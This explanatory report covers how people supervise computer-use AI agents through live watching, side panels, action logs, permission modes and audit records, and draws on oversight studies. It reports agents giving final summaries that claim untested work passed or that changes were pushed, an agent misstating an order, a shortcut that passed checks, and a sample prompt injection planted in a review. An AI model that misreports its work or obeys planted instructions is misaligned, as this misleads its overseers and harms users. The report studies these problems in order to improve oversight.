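# Human supervision of computer-use agents: live watching, action logs and unattended runs

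## What computer-use agents do and what supervising one requires

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling, much as a person would. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent works through whatever websites or programs the task involves. Supervising an agent means watching it work or checking afterwards, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define human oversight similarly in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. In their definition, a person monitors an AI-supported task and intervenes in it, typically while it is running, to reduce its risks sufficiently.

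### The agent's loop

Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, describe how these systems work as a loop. At step *t* the computer is in some state $s_t$, which includes every running process, visible or not. The agent gets only an observation $o_t$, often a screenshot of whatever is in the foreground. From that observation and the user's instruction $i$ it picks an action $a_t$:

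$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which gives each possible action a probability, so the same screen and instruction can lead to different clicks on different runs. The action changes the computer's state, the agent observes again, and the loop continues until the agent fulfills the instruction or hits a step limit. Most real tasks also require some memory of earlier screens.

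Suppose a user asks an agent to book two adult tickets for the science museum this Saturday morning and spend no more than 40 euros. The first screenshot shows an empty browser tab, so the agent types in the museum's name. The next shows the home page behind a cookie banner, so the agent closes the banner and clicks "Tickets". A calendar appears, and the agent has to convert the abstract action "choose Saturday" into a click at particular screen coordinates, a step researchers call grounding. It clicks, checks the next screenshot, finds the 10:00 slot sold out and selects 11:30. It sets the number of adults to two, fills in the user's name and email address, pays with a saved card and reports that the tickets are booked. The job might take twenty turns round the loop.

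The agent sees the screen as a series of still images. In most of the research that Sager and colleagues reviewed, which runs to 2024, agents took a screenshot only after their own actions, on the assumption that nothing changes in between. On a live site, a slot can sell out between screenshots, or a page can finish loading and push the buttons down. A click also means very little by itself. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, contrast it with a structured call to a program, which names an operation and its arguments so that the receiving service can check them. A click's effect depends on the window layout, the timing, which field has focus, and state that the screen may not show.

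If a chatbot gets a museum's opening hours wrong, nothing happens until somebody acts on the answer. A computer-use agent that makes a mistake may have transferred money or overwritten a file before the user knows. Sager and colleagues draw their boundary at this difference, excluding systems that only give advice for a human to follow. Zhu and Cai add that the agent's actions often affect other people too, such as when it cancels a booking or sends a message.

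### Why failure is ordinary

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, call failure "a normal and ordinary part of agentic systems". They argue that users who give an agent a goal also leave it to judge how to reach that goal. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the goal-plan-execution gap.

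In the museum task, "Saturday morning" is a goal with holes in it. If the morning slots are gone, is 12:15 near enough, or would the user rather go on Sunday? A friend running the errand would ask, or would know. The agent may settle the question wrongly in its plan and then execute that plan perfectly. On another run the plan is fine and the execution goes astray, because the calendar redraws and the click lands on the wrong day. Small slips also compound. An agent that got each of twenty steps right with probability 0.99, and never repaired a slip, would finish cleanly about 82% of the time. (That is an illustration. Real agents do repair some of their slips.)

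Passi and Singh collected cases in a computational biology laboratory that are harder to catch than a wrong click, because the results looked right. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory computes an average for each fly and then averages across flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the numbers fell within tolerance and the run passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's method. The lead researcher also described an error that occurs when the agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. Every label shifts by a single video frame, but the code runs without an error message and the plot still looks plausible. This is a silent failure, meaning a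 wrong result with no error message or other visible sign.

The laboratory was testing coding agents on benchmark tasks, and the fieldwork doesn't measure how often such things happen. It does show that acceptable-looking output is weak evidence of acceptable work. The same is true of computer use, where the confirmation page for the wrong Saturday looks just like the one for the right Saturday. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often but never to stop failing entirely. Zhu and Cai record large gains on computer-use benchmarks. But even an agent that made every click correctly would have to guess how much latitude "morning" allows, so the first conversion, from goal to plan, will probably still produce errors after the second has become dependable.

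Other people cause some of an agent's failures. Prompt injection is text planted in a page, file or message that an agent mistakes for an instruction. For example, a visitor's review on the museum's site might tell AI assistants to forward the booking confirmation to a certain address before continuing. A person would ignore this line, but an agent may follow it. Zhu and Cai note that an injection can redirect the same mouse and keyboard control that makes the agent useful. A dark pattern is an interface designed to steer users into choices against their interest, such as a basket page with a six-euro "flexible ticket" already ticked and the option to remove it in pale grey at the bottom. Designers aim dark patterns at people, but agents have to use the same pages.

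### Where a person can come in

A person can supervise an agent before the task, while it runs, at checkpoints (planned points where the agent stops for a person), and after it has ended. Passi and Singh use three categories, steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing, and count approval stops as part of monitoring. This report treats checkpoints separately because each requires a single judgment, while watching requires continuous attention.

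Before the task, the user sets limits, such as a price cap, which sites the agent may visit, and whether it may pay. The user may also review the agent's plan, reading the intended steps and editing or refusing them. Misunderstandings are easiest to correct at this stage, but they are also hardest to foresee. According to Passi and Singh, sparse guidance leaves the agent to guess, while exhaustive guidance takes so much effort that the user might as well have done the job.

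In a supervised run, a person watches the task from start to finish and can stop it. They can also take direct control of the browser mid-task, which is called a takeover, perhaps to pick the date by hand. At a checkpoint, the agent often shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one specific action. In the museum example, the obvious place for one is just before payment. Afterwards, the person has the result and the action log, a step-by-step record of what the agent did. By then it may still be possible to correct a wrong date, but not to reverse a non-refundable payment. In an unattended run, nobody is watching, so the person can intervene before the end only at checkpoints that can reach them elsewhere.

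### From an error to its correction

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control", because they could interrupt the agent, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. Passi and Singh object that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Langer and colleagues argue more generally that oversight is effective only if the person has epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

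The list comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who define each term:

- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A stop button that does not work gives the person only a "pseudo-option".
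- Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A conflicting role can undermine this, as when a hiring manager must also police the fairness of the hiring software.

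Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a user who could not see or stop a bad purchase is not to blame for it, even after clicking "allow" earlier. Passi and Singh worry about such users, and borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

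The conditions are easier to apply as a sequence. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of the same seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether the relevant cue is available, whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, whether the overseer can act, and whether a workable intervention exists. For one user and one agent, this comes down to four steps: the error has to appear on the display, the person has to look, they have to recognise it as an error, and it must still be possible to stop or undo the action. The first and third steps depend on epistemic access, the fourth on causal power, and the second mostly on self-control and fitting intentions.

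Gaube and colleagues attach no probabilities to their steps, and the ones below are invented to show the arithmetic. Let the display show the error with probability 0.9. Given that, the person looks with probability 0.7, recognises what they see with probability 0.5, and can still stop or undo it with probability 0.8:

$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.252$$

The supervisor corrects about a quarter of the errors, even though each link succeeds at least half the time. Each probability assumes that the earlier links succeeded, so multiplying them does not require the links to be independent.

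| Change to the invented example | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| The display shows every error | 0.28 |
| Every recognised error can be stopped or undone | 0.32 |
| Recognition rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Every link is perfect except recognition | 0.50 |

Supervision can be no more effective than its weakest step. Helping the user recognise a wrong date nearly doubles the success rate, while perfecting the stop button adds only a few percentage points.

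The links also affect one another. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Displaying the full log might raise the first link to 1 but overwhelm the user, lowering recognition to 0.4. The product would then be 0.22, lower than before.

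Checking again later helps, but less than one might hope. Two independent checks that each catch 25% of errors would together catch 44%. The checks are rarely independent, though, because a user who missed the wrong Saturday during the run has probably misremembered the date and will miss it again in the log.

### Bainbridge's ironies, automation bias and complacency

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may "expand rather than eliminate" problems with its human operator. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), her first irony is that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. The person monitoring the system also needs skill, because an unskilled person would not know what to look for and would be useless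 if they had to take over. Someone who has let an agent make every booking for a year is in a mild version of this position, because they use the booking site themselves only when something has gone wrong.

Two habits weaken the second and third links in particular. Automation bias is using a system's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in a definition that Sterz and colleagues quote. For example, the agent reports that the tickets are for Saturday, and the user accepts the report instead of opening the confirmation. Complacency is checking a system less because it has worked well so far. Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other work is rational when a system seldom fails, and that a long spell without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited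 to long passive monitoring.

Passi and Singh conclude that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. That is plausible, but outcomes don't necessarily get worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent errs in 20 tasks out of 100, and the supervisor above corrects about 5 of those errors and lets 15 through. If a replacement agent errs in only 5 tasks out of 100, and the chance that the supervisor looks falls from 0.7 to 0.2, fewer than 5 errors get through, but the supervisor corrects only about one error in every 280 tasks. That is probably acceptable if the remaining errors involve museum slots, but it may well not be if they involve bank transfers.

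## What the side panel and the action log show, and what they leave out

A supervisor can correct only the errors that show up on the page, in the side panel (the strip beside the page where the agent reports its steps) or in the action log. The software that runs the agent records some of this material. The model writes the rest as prose, which can be wrong about what the agent did.

### One click, from command to summary

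In the museum booking, the agent receives a screenshot of the calendar just before it clicks "Saturday". The model then writes a sentence, perhaps "I'll select Saturday", and a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format that names an operation (click) and its arguments (a position on the page). The software carries out the click and returns a tool result, often with a new screenshot. The panel condenses all this into a line such as "Selected Saturday". About twenty turns later, the model writes a closing summary of the whole job.

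| Part of the entry | Where it comes from | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Command: click at this position | The model writes it, the software executes and records it | The agent issued this click |
| Tool result: no error | Software | The click went through, though perhaps on the wrong day |
| Screenshot after the click | Software | What the page displayed at that moment |
| Stated reason: "I'll select Saturday" | Model | What the agent announced |
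| One-line description: "Selected Saturday" | Either | Depends on which |
| Closing summary: "Booked for Saturday, 11:30" | Model | What the agent claims |

Either software or the model can write the one-line description. Software builds it from the command, so the result is accurate but nearly useless, like "Clicked at 412, 530". A description written by the model is easier to read, but it is another claim by the model.

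Suppose an agent tries to click Saturday in a calendar, but the calendar redraws and the click lands on Sunday. The record contains the command as issued, the tool result contains no error, and the description reads "Selected Saturday". Only the screenshot shows the mistake, and the closing summary will probably give Saturday too.

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a manual page for administrators of its Claude models, includes a sample record of a small coding task. The user asks Claude to fix a failing test. Claude says it will read the test file first and calls a tool named "Read". The next entry contains the file's text and a field showing that no error occurred. In the last entry, Claude explains that the test relied on an out-of-date expiry time and adds "I've updated it." But the sample contains no command that edits the file, which is easy to miss. Anthropic presumably shortened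 the example to fit the page, so it isn't evidence of a real failure. Still, someone auditing a real record like this one should not accept Claude's statement that it updated the file.

### What users want to see

Showing every part of every entry would overwhelm the user, so designers have to choose what to include. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort the design choices into 21 areas. They examined nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's Operator and the research system Magentic-UI, and revised their scheme after interviewing eight practitioners in design and AI. Six of the areas concern what the user sees of the agent's activity: where on the page it is acting, what it is doing, why, what it will do next, the overall plan with any changes, and whether it is running, finished or waiting.

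They then recruited 20 employees of a large technology company to use what looked like a working browser agent, though a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. Participants saw a chat thread, the web page and an interrupt button, and did six tasks on either a holiday-rental site or a shopping site. The "agent" got stuck in a loop in one task, and in another it ran smoothly but picked the wrong option.

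Participants wanted the agent's actions always visible on screen, with a cursor they could tell apart from their own. They also said they wouldn't watch closely in real use because, as one put it, doing so "would not [be] saving a whole lot of time or energy". For when they were doing something else, they asked for a progress indicator, the duration and a note of whether each step had worked. Several wanted a short account by default, with more detail on request.

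Some participants wanted a plan every time, to check that the agent had understood them, while others wanted one only for long, risky or unfamiliar tasks. If the agent departed from a plan the user had agreed to, participants wanted to be told, either at that moment or at the end.

One participant wanted the display to show every point at which the agent had to make a decision, but not messages such as one saying that the agent was clicking the only button on a page. This would shorten the log a great deal, but it depends on the model marking each decision as a decision. An agent that treats 12:15 as "morning", for example, may write nothing about that choice.

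Cheng and colleagues recorded participants' preferences but did not test whether any display helped people catch more errors. All 20 participants worked for one company and already knew something about such agents. The mock panel showed little beyond the user's own requests and a "task completed" message, which may partly explain why participants wanted more detail.

### Claude's side panel and its permission modes

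Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, places the panel next to the user's browser page, so the user can watch Claude work on the page itself. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the extension puts the tabs it opens into a coloured group so users can tell them from their own. Claude keeps working when the user switches to another tab, and can notify the user when it needs permission or has finished.

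How much the user sees before an action depends on the permission mode, and Anthropic has changed which mode it recommends. In 2025, Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome* recommended approving each action when first exploring the extension. For recurring tasks, it told users to watch how Claude executed each step and refine the instructions until the whole task ran reliably, and only then switch to a mode called "act without asking".

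In 2026 Anthropic turned the side panel into a session of Claude Cowork, its product for longer, multi-step work. The new panel starts in "Automatically approve". Users can still switch to "Manually approve", or return to the older "classic" panel, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes how these differ:

| Panel and mode | Before the task | Before an action |
|---|---|---|
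| Classic panel, "Manually approve" | A plan naming the websites and the approach, which the user approves or sends back | No prompt within the plan, except for sensitive actions |
| Cowork panel, "Manually approve" | Perhaps a clarifying question, but no plan to approve | A prompt to allow the action once, allow everything on that site, or deny it |
| Cowork panel, "Automatically approve" (the starting mode) | No plan to approve | An automated safety check, and a prompt only in some cases |

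A third mode, "Skip all approvals", removes the automated check as well.

In the starting mode, the check looks for signs of prompt injection (planted instructions) or of data leaving the user's control. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says the check also compares consequential actions, such as submitting a form or sending a message, with the user's original request. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about each step.

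This kind of check may well stop an injected instruction to forward the booking confirmation. It is much less likely to catch the agent picking 12:15 for a user who asked for the morning, because that action is harmless and roughly matches the request. An approval prompt would have shown the user the chosen slot before the agent committed to it. In the new panel's starting mode, the user gets neither that prompt nor a plan to read, and has to notice the slot on the live page or in the record. Anthropic advises users to stay close, or to switch back to manual approval, for work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name.

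Under the current guide, Claude needs consent in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorisations, enter potentially sensitive information or permanently delete things. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* still listed deletion among the actions Claude could not take at all.

Anthropic's documentation is less clear about payment, the step in the museum task where a mistake costs money. The current guide prohibits purchases regardless of permissions. But the announcement of the new panel says Claude asks before making a purchase, and the product page, *Claude in Chrome*, says that purchases "wait for you". Under either rule, the agent can't pay silently, but users will have to try a purchase to find out whether it asks or refuses.

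### How plans and final reports compare with the actions

Someone who didn't watch the run will probably read the closing summary first, and perhaps nothing else. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the work such summaries include. They used 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, that developers had recorded while working with coding agents on their own projects. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, its command log and its final message.

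To compare the final messages with the action logs, the researchers sorted the contents of both into six types of action, including reading, writing and executing. They then matched each claim in a final message to at most one action in the log. On average, the messages referred to 9.4% of the actions. When a model tried to reconstruct the log from the final message alone, it scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

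Those figures look worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since one claim could match only one action, a report of that length could cover at most 4 of the 59, about 7%, however good it was. A sentence like "I updated all twelve tests" would get credit for one action. The reconstruction score has the same problem. A reader who inferred four actions from the report, and got all four right, would score

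$$\frac{2 \times 4}{4 + 59} \approx 0.13$$

and the actual median was 0.143. So both numbers mostly measure brevity, which is what people want from a summary.

Nearly all the reports were sketchy, whether or not the run had gone to plan. A supervisor therefore can't use a sketchy report as a warning sign. The reconstruction score had essentially no correlation (−0.006) with how far the agent strayed from its plan. Reports on work that the developer later changed or removed left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than other reports did.

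Agents dropped 27.7% of their planned steps on average. This is no scandal either, since a plan made before reading the code may deserve to be dropped, and straying from the plan did not predict whether a developer later changed the work. But it matters what the agent writes afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated whether the report *R* resembled the plan *P* more than it resembled the log *L*:

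$$\text{Rep} = \frac{LCS(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{LCS(R,L)}{|R|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it made the edit and the tests pass. Both steps in the report appear in the plan, but only the edit appears in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

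Across 2,327 sessions the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. The index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55 that barely changed after adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report. Agents that had followed their plans wrote reports that matched their actions, while those that had largely abandoned their plans tended to write reports that resembled the original plan.

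The measure is coarse, because six action types and four claims leave room for accidental matches, and it doesn't show why the drift occurs. One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another included the claim that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log ended with a status check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model count unsupported claims throughout the corpus, but it agreed so poorly with their own reading of a sample that they drew no conclusion from the count (kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

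All of these were coding agents, and 82.9% of the sessions came from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers considered GUI-Odyssey, a collection of screen-based tasks, but it stores only action types and screen coordinates, not what the agent wrote. Reports by computer-use agents are probably harder to check. A file name in a report can be matched to the same name in a command, but "Saturday" has to be matched to a position on a calendar that may have been redrawn since.

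### What never reaches the log

Even a reader with the full log and unlimited patience will miss things that never produced a command.

Options the agent didn't consider don't appear in the side panel or the action log. One participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues worried about being taken to one product without learning that a similar one existed. The museum may sell a cheaper family ticket on another page, and even if the agent made the booking without error, that ticket would not appear in the log. Other participants wanted the agent to display the paths it hadn't taken, perhaps as a tree, so that they could send it back to an earlier branch. Such a display would include only alternatives the agent had noticed, so the family ticket would still be missing.

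Incomplete searches are nearly as hard to see. A participant pointed out that watching the agent scroll through rentals would reveal that it had "only looked at these six". The summary might truthfully name the cheapest of the six as the cheapest the agent found. The log would list the pages visited, but the reader would need to know how many rentals the site had to notice the problem. Reports seldom mention such omissions. In the coding sessions, only 5.3% of claims were about something the agent had *not* done.

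The log records the agent's assumptions without marking them as assumptions. If the agent assumes that both visitors are adults, or picks one of two saved email addresses, the resulting entry looks the same as a value the user supplied. Passi and Singh described a similar problem in a fruit-fly analysis, where an agent treated one fly as representative of the group and nothing marked this part of the method as an assumption.

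The log also leaves out effects outside the screen. Pressing "Confirm" might send an email to a colleague, start a subscription through a box that was already ticked, or leave a second pair of tickets reserved in an abandoned basket, but the log shows one click in each case. Anthropic acknowledges a related limit in its own records of sessions on users' machines, which contain the user's requests and Claude's output but "not what occurred on the device".

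### Whether an organisation can keep and audit the record

A company whose staff use such an agent may need the log months later, after a complaint or a suspected leak. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API (which a company's reviewers use to retrieve records) did not capture Cowork activity. It told companies that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

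The Compliance API now captures Cowork sessions, according to Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* had announced session transcripts for Enterprise customers, initially as a beta. Administrators still can't centrally delete the history that local sessions leave on employees' computers.

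The audit log is a separate record with much less detail. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, explains that it lists who did what and when, without prompts or responses. Companies can also stream events to their own monitoring systems through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. These events include whether the agent received permission for a tool call and, in automatic mode, the safety check's verdict. This helps companies find out whether a person or a classifier allowed an action, but Anthropic cautions that the stream does not replace audit logging for compliance.

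| Record | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a session on the user's machine | Prompts, responses, commands and the text of results | Six years by default, or the company's own limit; at most 30 days under Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law |
| Transcript of a Cowork session in the cloud | The same | No default limit |
| Exported audit log | Events and identifiers, without conversation text | The past 180 days, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs* |
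| OpenTelemetry events | Metadata in current versions, with text only if the company turns it on | Whatever the company decides |

The largest gap in a computer-use agent's transcripts is the missing screenshots. Anthropic leaves out images and the model's reasoning, and the local transcripts have a placeholder where each image was. An auditor could therefore read that the agent clicked at a certain position and then claimed to have selected Saturday, but couldn't see the calendar. The screenshots do exist elsewhere for a while. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns users that screenshots become part of the conversation, and that Anthropic may keep a copy of the latest one in its record of an automated safety check. The transcript that the company's reviewer retrieves is separate from both the conversation and that record.

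If the user's software cancels a request before the model finishes responding, the local transcript also omits that response, including any part already displayed. So if a supervisor presses stop after reading something alarming, that text may be missing from the record.

A company also has to turn on the Compliance API in advance, because Anthropic captures transcripts of local sessions only while the API is active, and missing transcripts can't be added later. The transcript manual lists the extension's built-in chat under local sessions and Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone under cloud sessions, but it doesn't classify Cowork sessions started in the Chrome side panel. Local and cloud sessions have different retention rules, so an administrator who depends on these records should run a test session from the panel and check whether and where it appears.

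## Watching a task live: what people notice and what they miss

A live view shows the user the page or screen while the agent is acting on it. The user can see things that the log leaves out, such as a family ticket advertised in the corner of a museum's page, and can spot a wrong date while there is still time to change it. This only helps if the user is watching, so OpenAI tried requiring the user to be present.

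### Watch mode

Watch mode, a feature of OpenAI's Operator and its successor ChatGPT agent, lets the agent proceed on sensitive sites only while the user is present. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes it as "requiring user supervision on certain sites", but doesn't list the sites or explain how the software detects that somebody is watching. When ChatGPT agent launched, VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported that watch mode "pauses execution when a user becomes inactive", so it probably relied on some sign of activity. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, ties the requirement to sensitive tasks rather than particular sites.

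OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now sends users to ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser runs on a remote machine. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task can continue after the user leaves the conversation, but it pauses if ChatGPT needs information or a confirmation. At launch, the cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so it could not use the accounts where a supervisor's absence matters most.

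Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's cloud browser can now handle sites that require a login. The agent stops at the login page and shows a form, and the user types in the password. The user has to be present for this step but doesn't have to stay afterwards. OpenAI's launch documentation did not require anyone to watch, and it is unclear whether OpenAI added such a rule when it added logins.

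Even a working watch mode could only detect that a user was active. Someone answering email in another window might satisfy it without ever looking at the agent's page.

### Long watches

People who look at the screen still miss things, and they miss more as time passes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were failing to spot submarines on long patrols. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a plain clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second, but twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and participants had to press a key when they saw this happen. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour.

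A decline over two hours matters little for a museum booking, which takes a few minutes, and more for someone who watches an agent through an afternoon of data entry. But Mackworth's participants missed about one signal in six even while they were fresh, even though they knew exactly what the signal looked like, whereas an agent's supervisor usually doesn't know what form the error will take.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

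In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what supervisors notice when a page is designed to mislead. They built mock shopping, social media and video sites for 16 tasks, each with one dark pattern. Six agents attempted the tasks first. Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator, the agent with the best record, on the other eight.

The supervisors watched recordings of Operator, so they avoided long waits and all saw the same behaviour. They could pause the video, let it play on to approve the agent's actions, or skip the task to reject them. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about dark patterns.

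| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults (a harmful option already selected) | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Trick questions (confusing wording beside a consent box) | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Hidden information (important terms disguised as irrelevant) | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
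| Forced registration (an optional account that looks compulsory) | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Hiding information (an extra item slipped into the basket) | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Social proof (misleading claims about what others chose) | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided it |

Tang and colleagues report a single outcome for each agent on each pattern, so there are no percentages for agents alone. On bad defaults, four of the six agents left the harmful setting in place and two stopped to ask. On trick questions, three agents fell for the wording, one avoided it and two stopped. On forced registration, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created the unnecessary account, while at least three other agents did not. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are now of historical interest.

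Tang and colleagues' table shows that people avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising in 10 of the 16 tasks, though the paper reports an improvement in 14. Avoidance was 100% either way in four tasks and fell in two. The losses are small, since each percentage rests on roughly ten to twelve people. The figures for forced registration fit four of ten people avoiding it alone and three of twelve avoiding it while supervising. Averaged over all 16 tasks, avoidance rose from 72% to about 85% with supervision.

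It is harder to tell how much of that rise came from watching. In earlier runs by itself, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. In the 11 tasks where it avoided the pattern, supervised runs succeeded 98% of the time on average, but the supervisor usually had nothing to catch. In the other five, supervised runs succeeded 54% of the time on average, against 33% for people working alone. If the recordings resembled the earlier runs, people did better when the agent asked them to decide, but still fell for the dark pattern nearly half the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of watching from the effect of being asked. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly prompted them, such as before it placed an order.

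Many participants also ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This counted as avoiding the dark pattern, even if they had never identified it. Participants had nothing to lose by quitting because they didn't need the goods, whereas a user who wants to visit a museum on Saturday has more reason to continue.

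### What supervisors stop seeing

Supervising an agent narrowed what people looked at. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. The difference is modest, but their explanations are consistent with it. Four participants said they had looked only at the item the agent selected and had missed manipulative claims attached to other products. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened, and another said of the agent's choice, "I did not even see other ones."

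This undermines one of the main advantages of a live view. A supervisor who follows the cursor to the 11:30 slot is judging that slot, and may pay no more attention to the family ticket on the same page than the agent did. One participant in the study accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and decided that the bags might be too small.

The layout made matters worse because it put the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight of the 22 supervisors said they switched back and forth between them and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

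The display also showed what the agent was doing but not why, and 13 participants said they had to infer its reasons. One saw it pick a product and assumed the product was the cheapest. Working out the agent's intentions takes attention away from reading the page. A guess can also lead a supervisor to skip a check, because someone who assumes that the agent compared prices has no reason to compare them again.

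Seeing the model's stated reasons might help a supervisor. In the first phase of the study, some agents wrote down a problem and carried on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a data-sharing box was already ticked and left it alone. In another task, Claude noted a duplicate item in the basket and went to the checkout anyway. People working alone corrected the duplicate 70% of the time. A supervisor might have caught it if the note had been easy to find among the messages about routine clicks.

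### Four croissants

The supervisors in that study could pause the recording. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) had people watch an agent act on a real site in real time. The 14 participants, all from one large technology company, spent half an hour designing how an agent should behave on a popular coffee chain's website, then ran their designs while logged in to a real account with payment details attached.

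These supervisors were unusually attentive because they were testing something they had just made, but seven of them still lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them. One watched a motionless page and wondered whether the agent was still deciding what to order or had already picked something and was waiting for the page to load, since the page would look the same either way.

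Another participant didn't realise that the agent had added four croissants to the cart. This participant had turned off the on-page previews, which highlighted each element for five seconds before the agent acted on it. They had also kept descriptions of actions out of the chat to avoid giving users too much information. A different participant was surprised to find four items at the checkout instead of one. Adding an item takes one quick click and may change only a small number in the corner of the page.

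Seven participants paused the agent to catch up. One stopped reading the chat and watched only the page, which was reasonable but meant missing the agent's explanations.

The explanations weren't always right either. When a participant asked for a large latte, the agent added a medium one but wrote that it had added a large. Someone reading only the chat would have approved the order. Liang and colleagues did not count how many errors people missed or test the same agent with and without previews, so the croissant example doesn't show how common the problem is or how much previews reduce it. But the previews address the problem directly by showing the action where it will happen and leaving time to press pause.

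### Taking part in the decisions

Whether people make choices themselves or follow an agent's choices affects how well they understand what is going on. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made route decisions in a car-navigation task at one of five levels of automation. At the lowest level, they decided everything themselves. At the three middle levels, an expert system advised them, acted with their consent, or acted unless they objected. At the highest level, the system decided alone.

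When the system then failed, the participants had to decide by themselves. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They had taken in the basic information about as well, but understood less of what it meant. This loss of understanding was smaller with intermediate levels of control. Endsley and Kiris attributed the problem mainly to the shift from active to passive processing. That shift would also explain why a supervisor can watch every click of a booking and still be unsure how the agent settled on 11:30.

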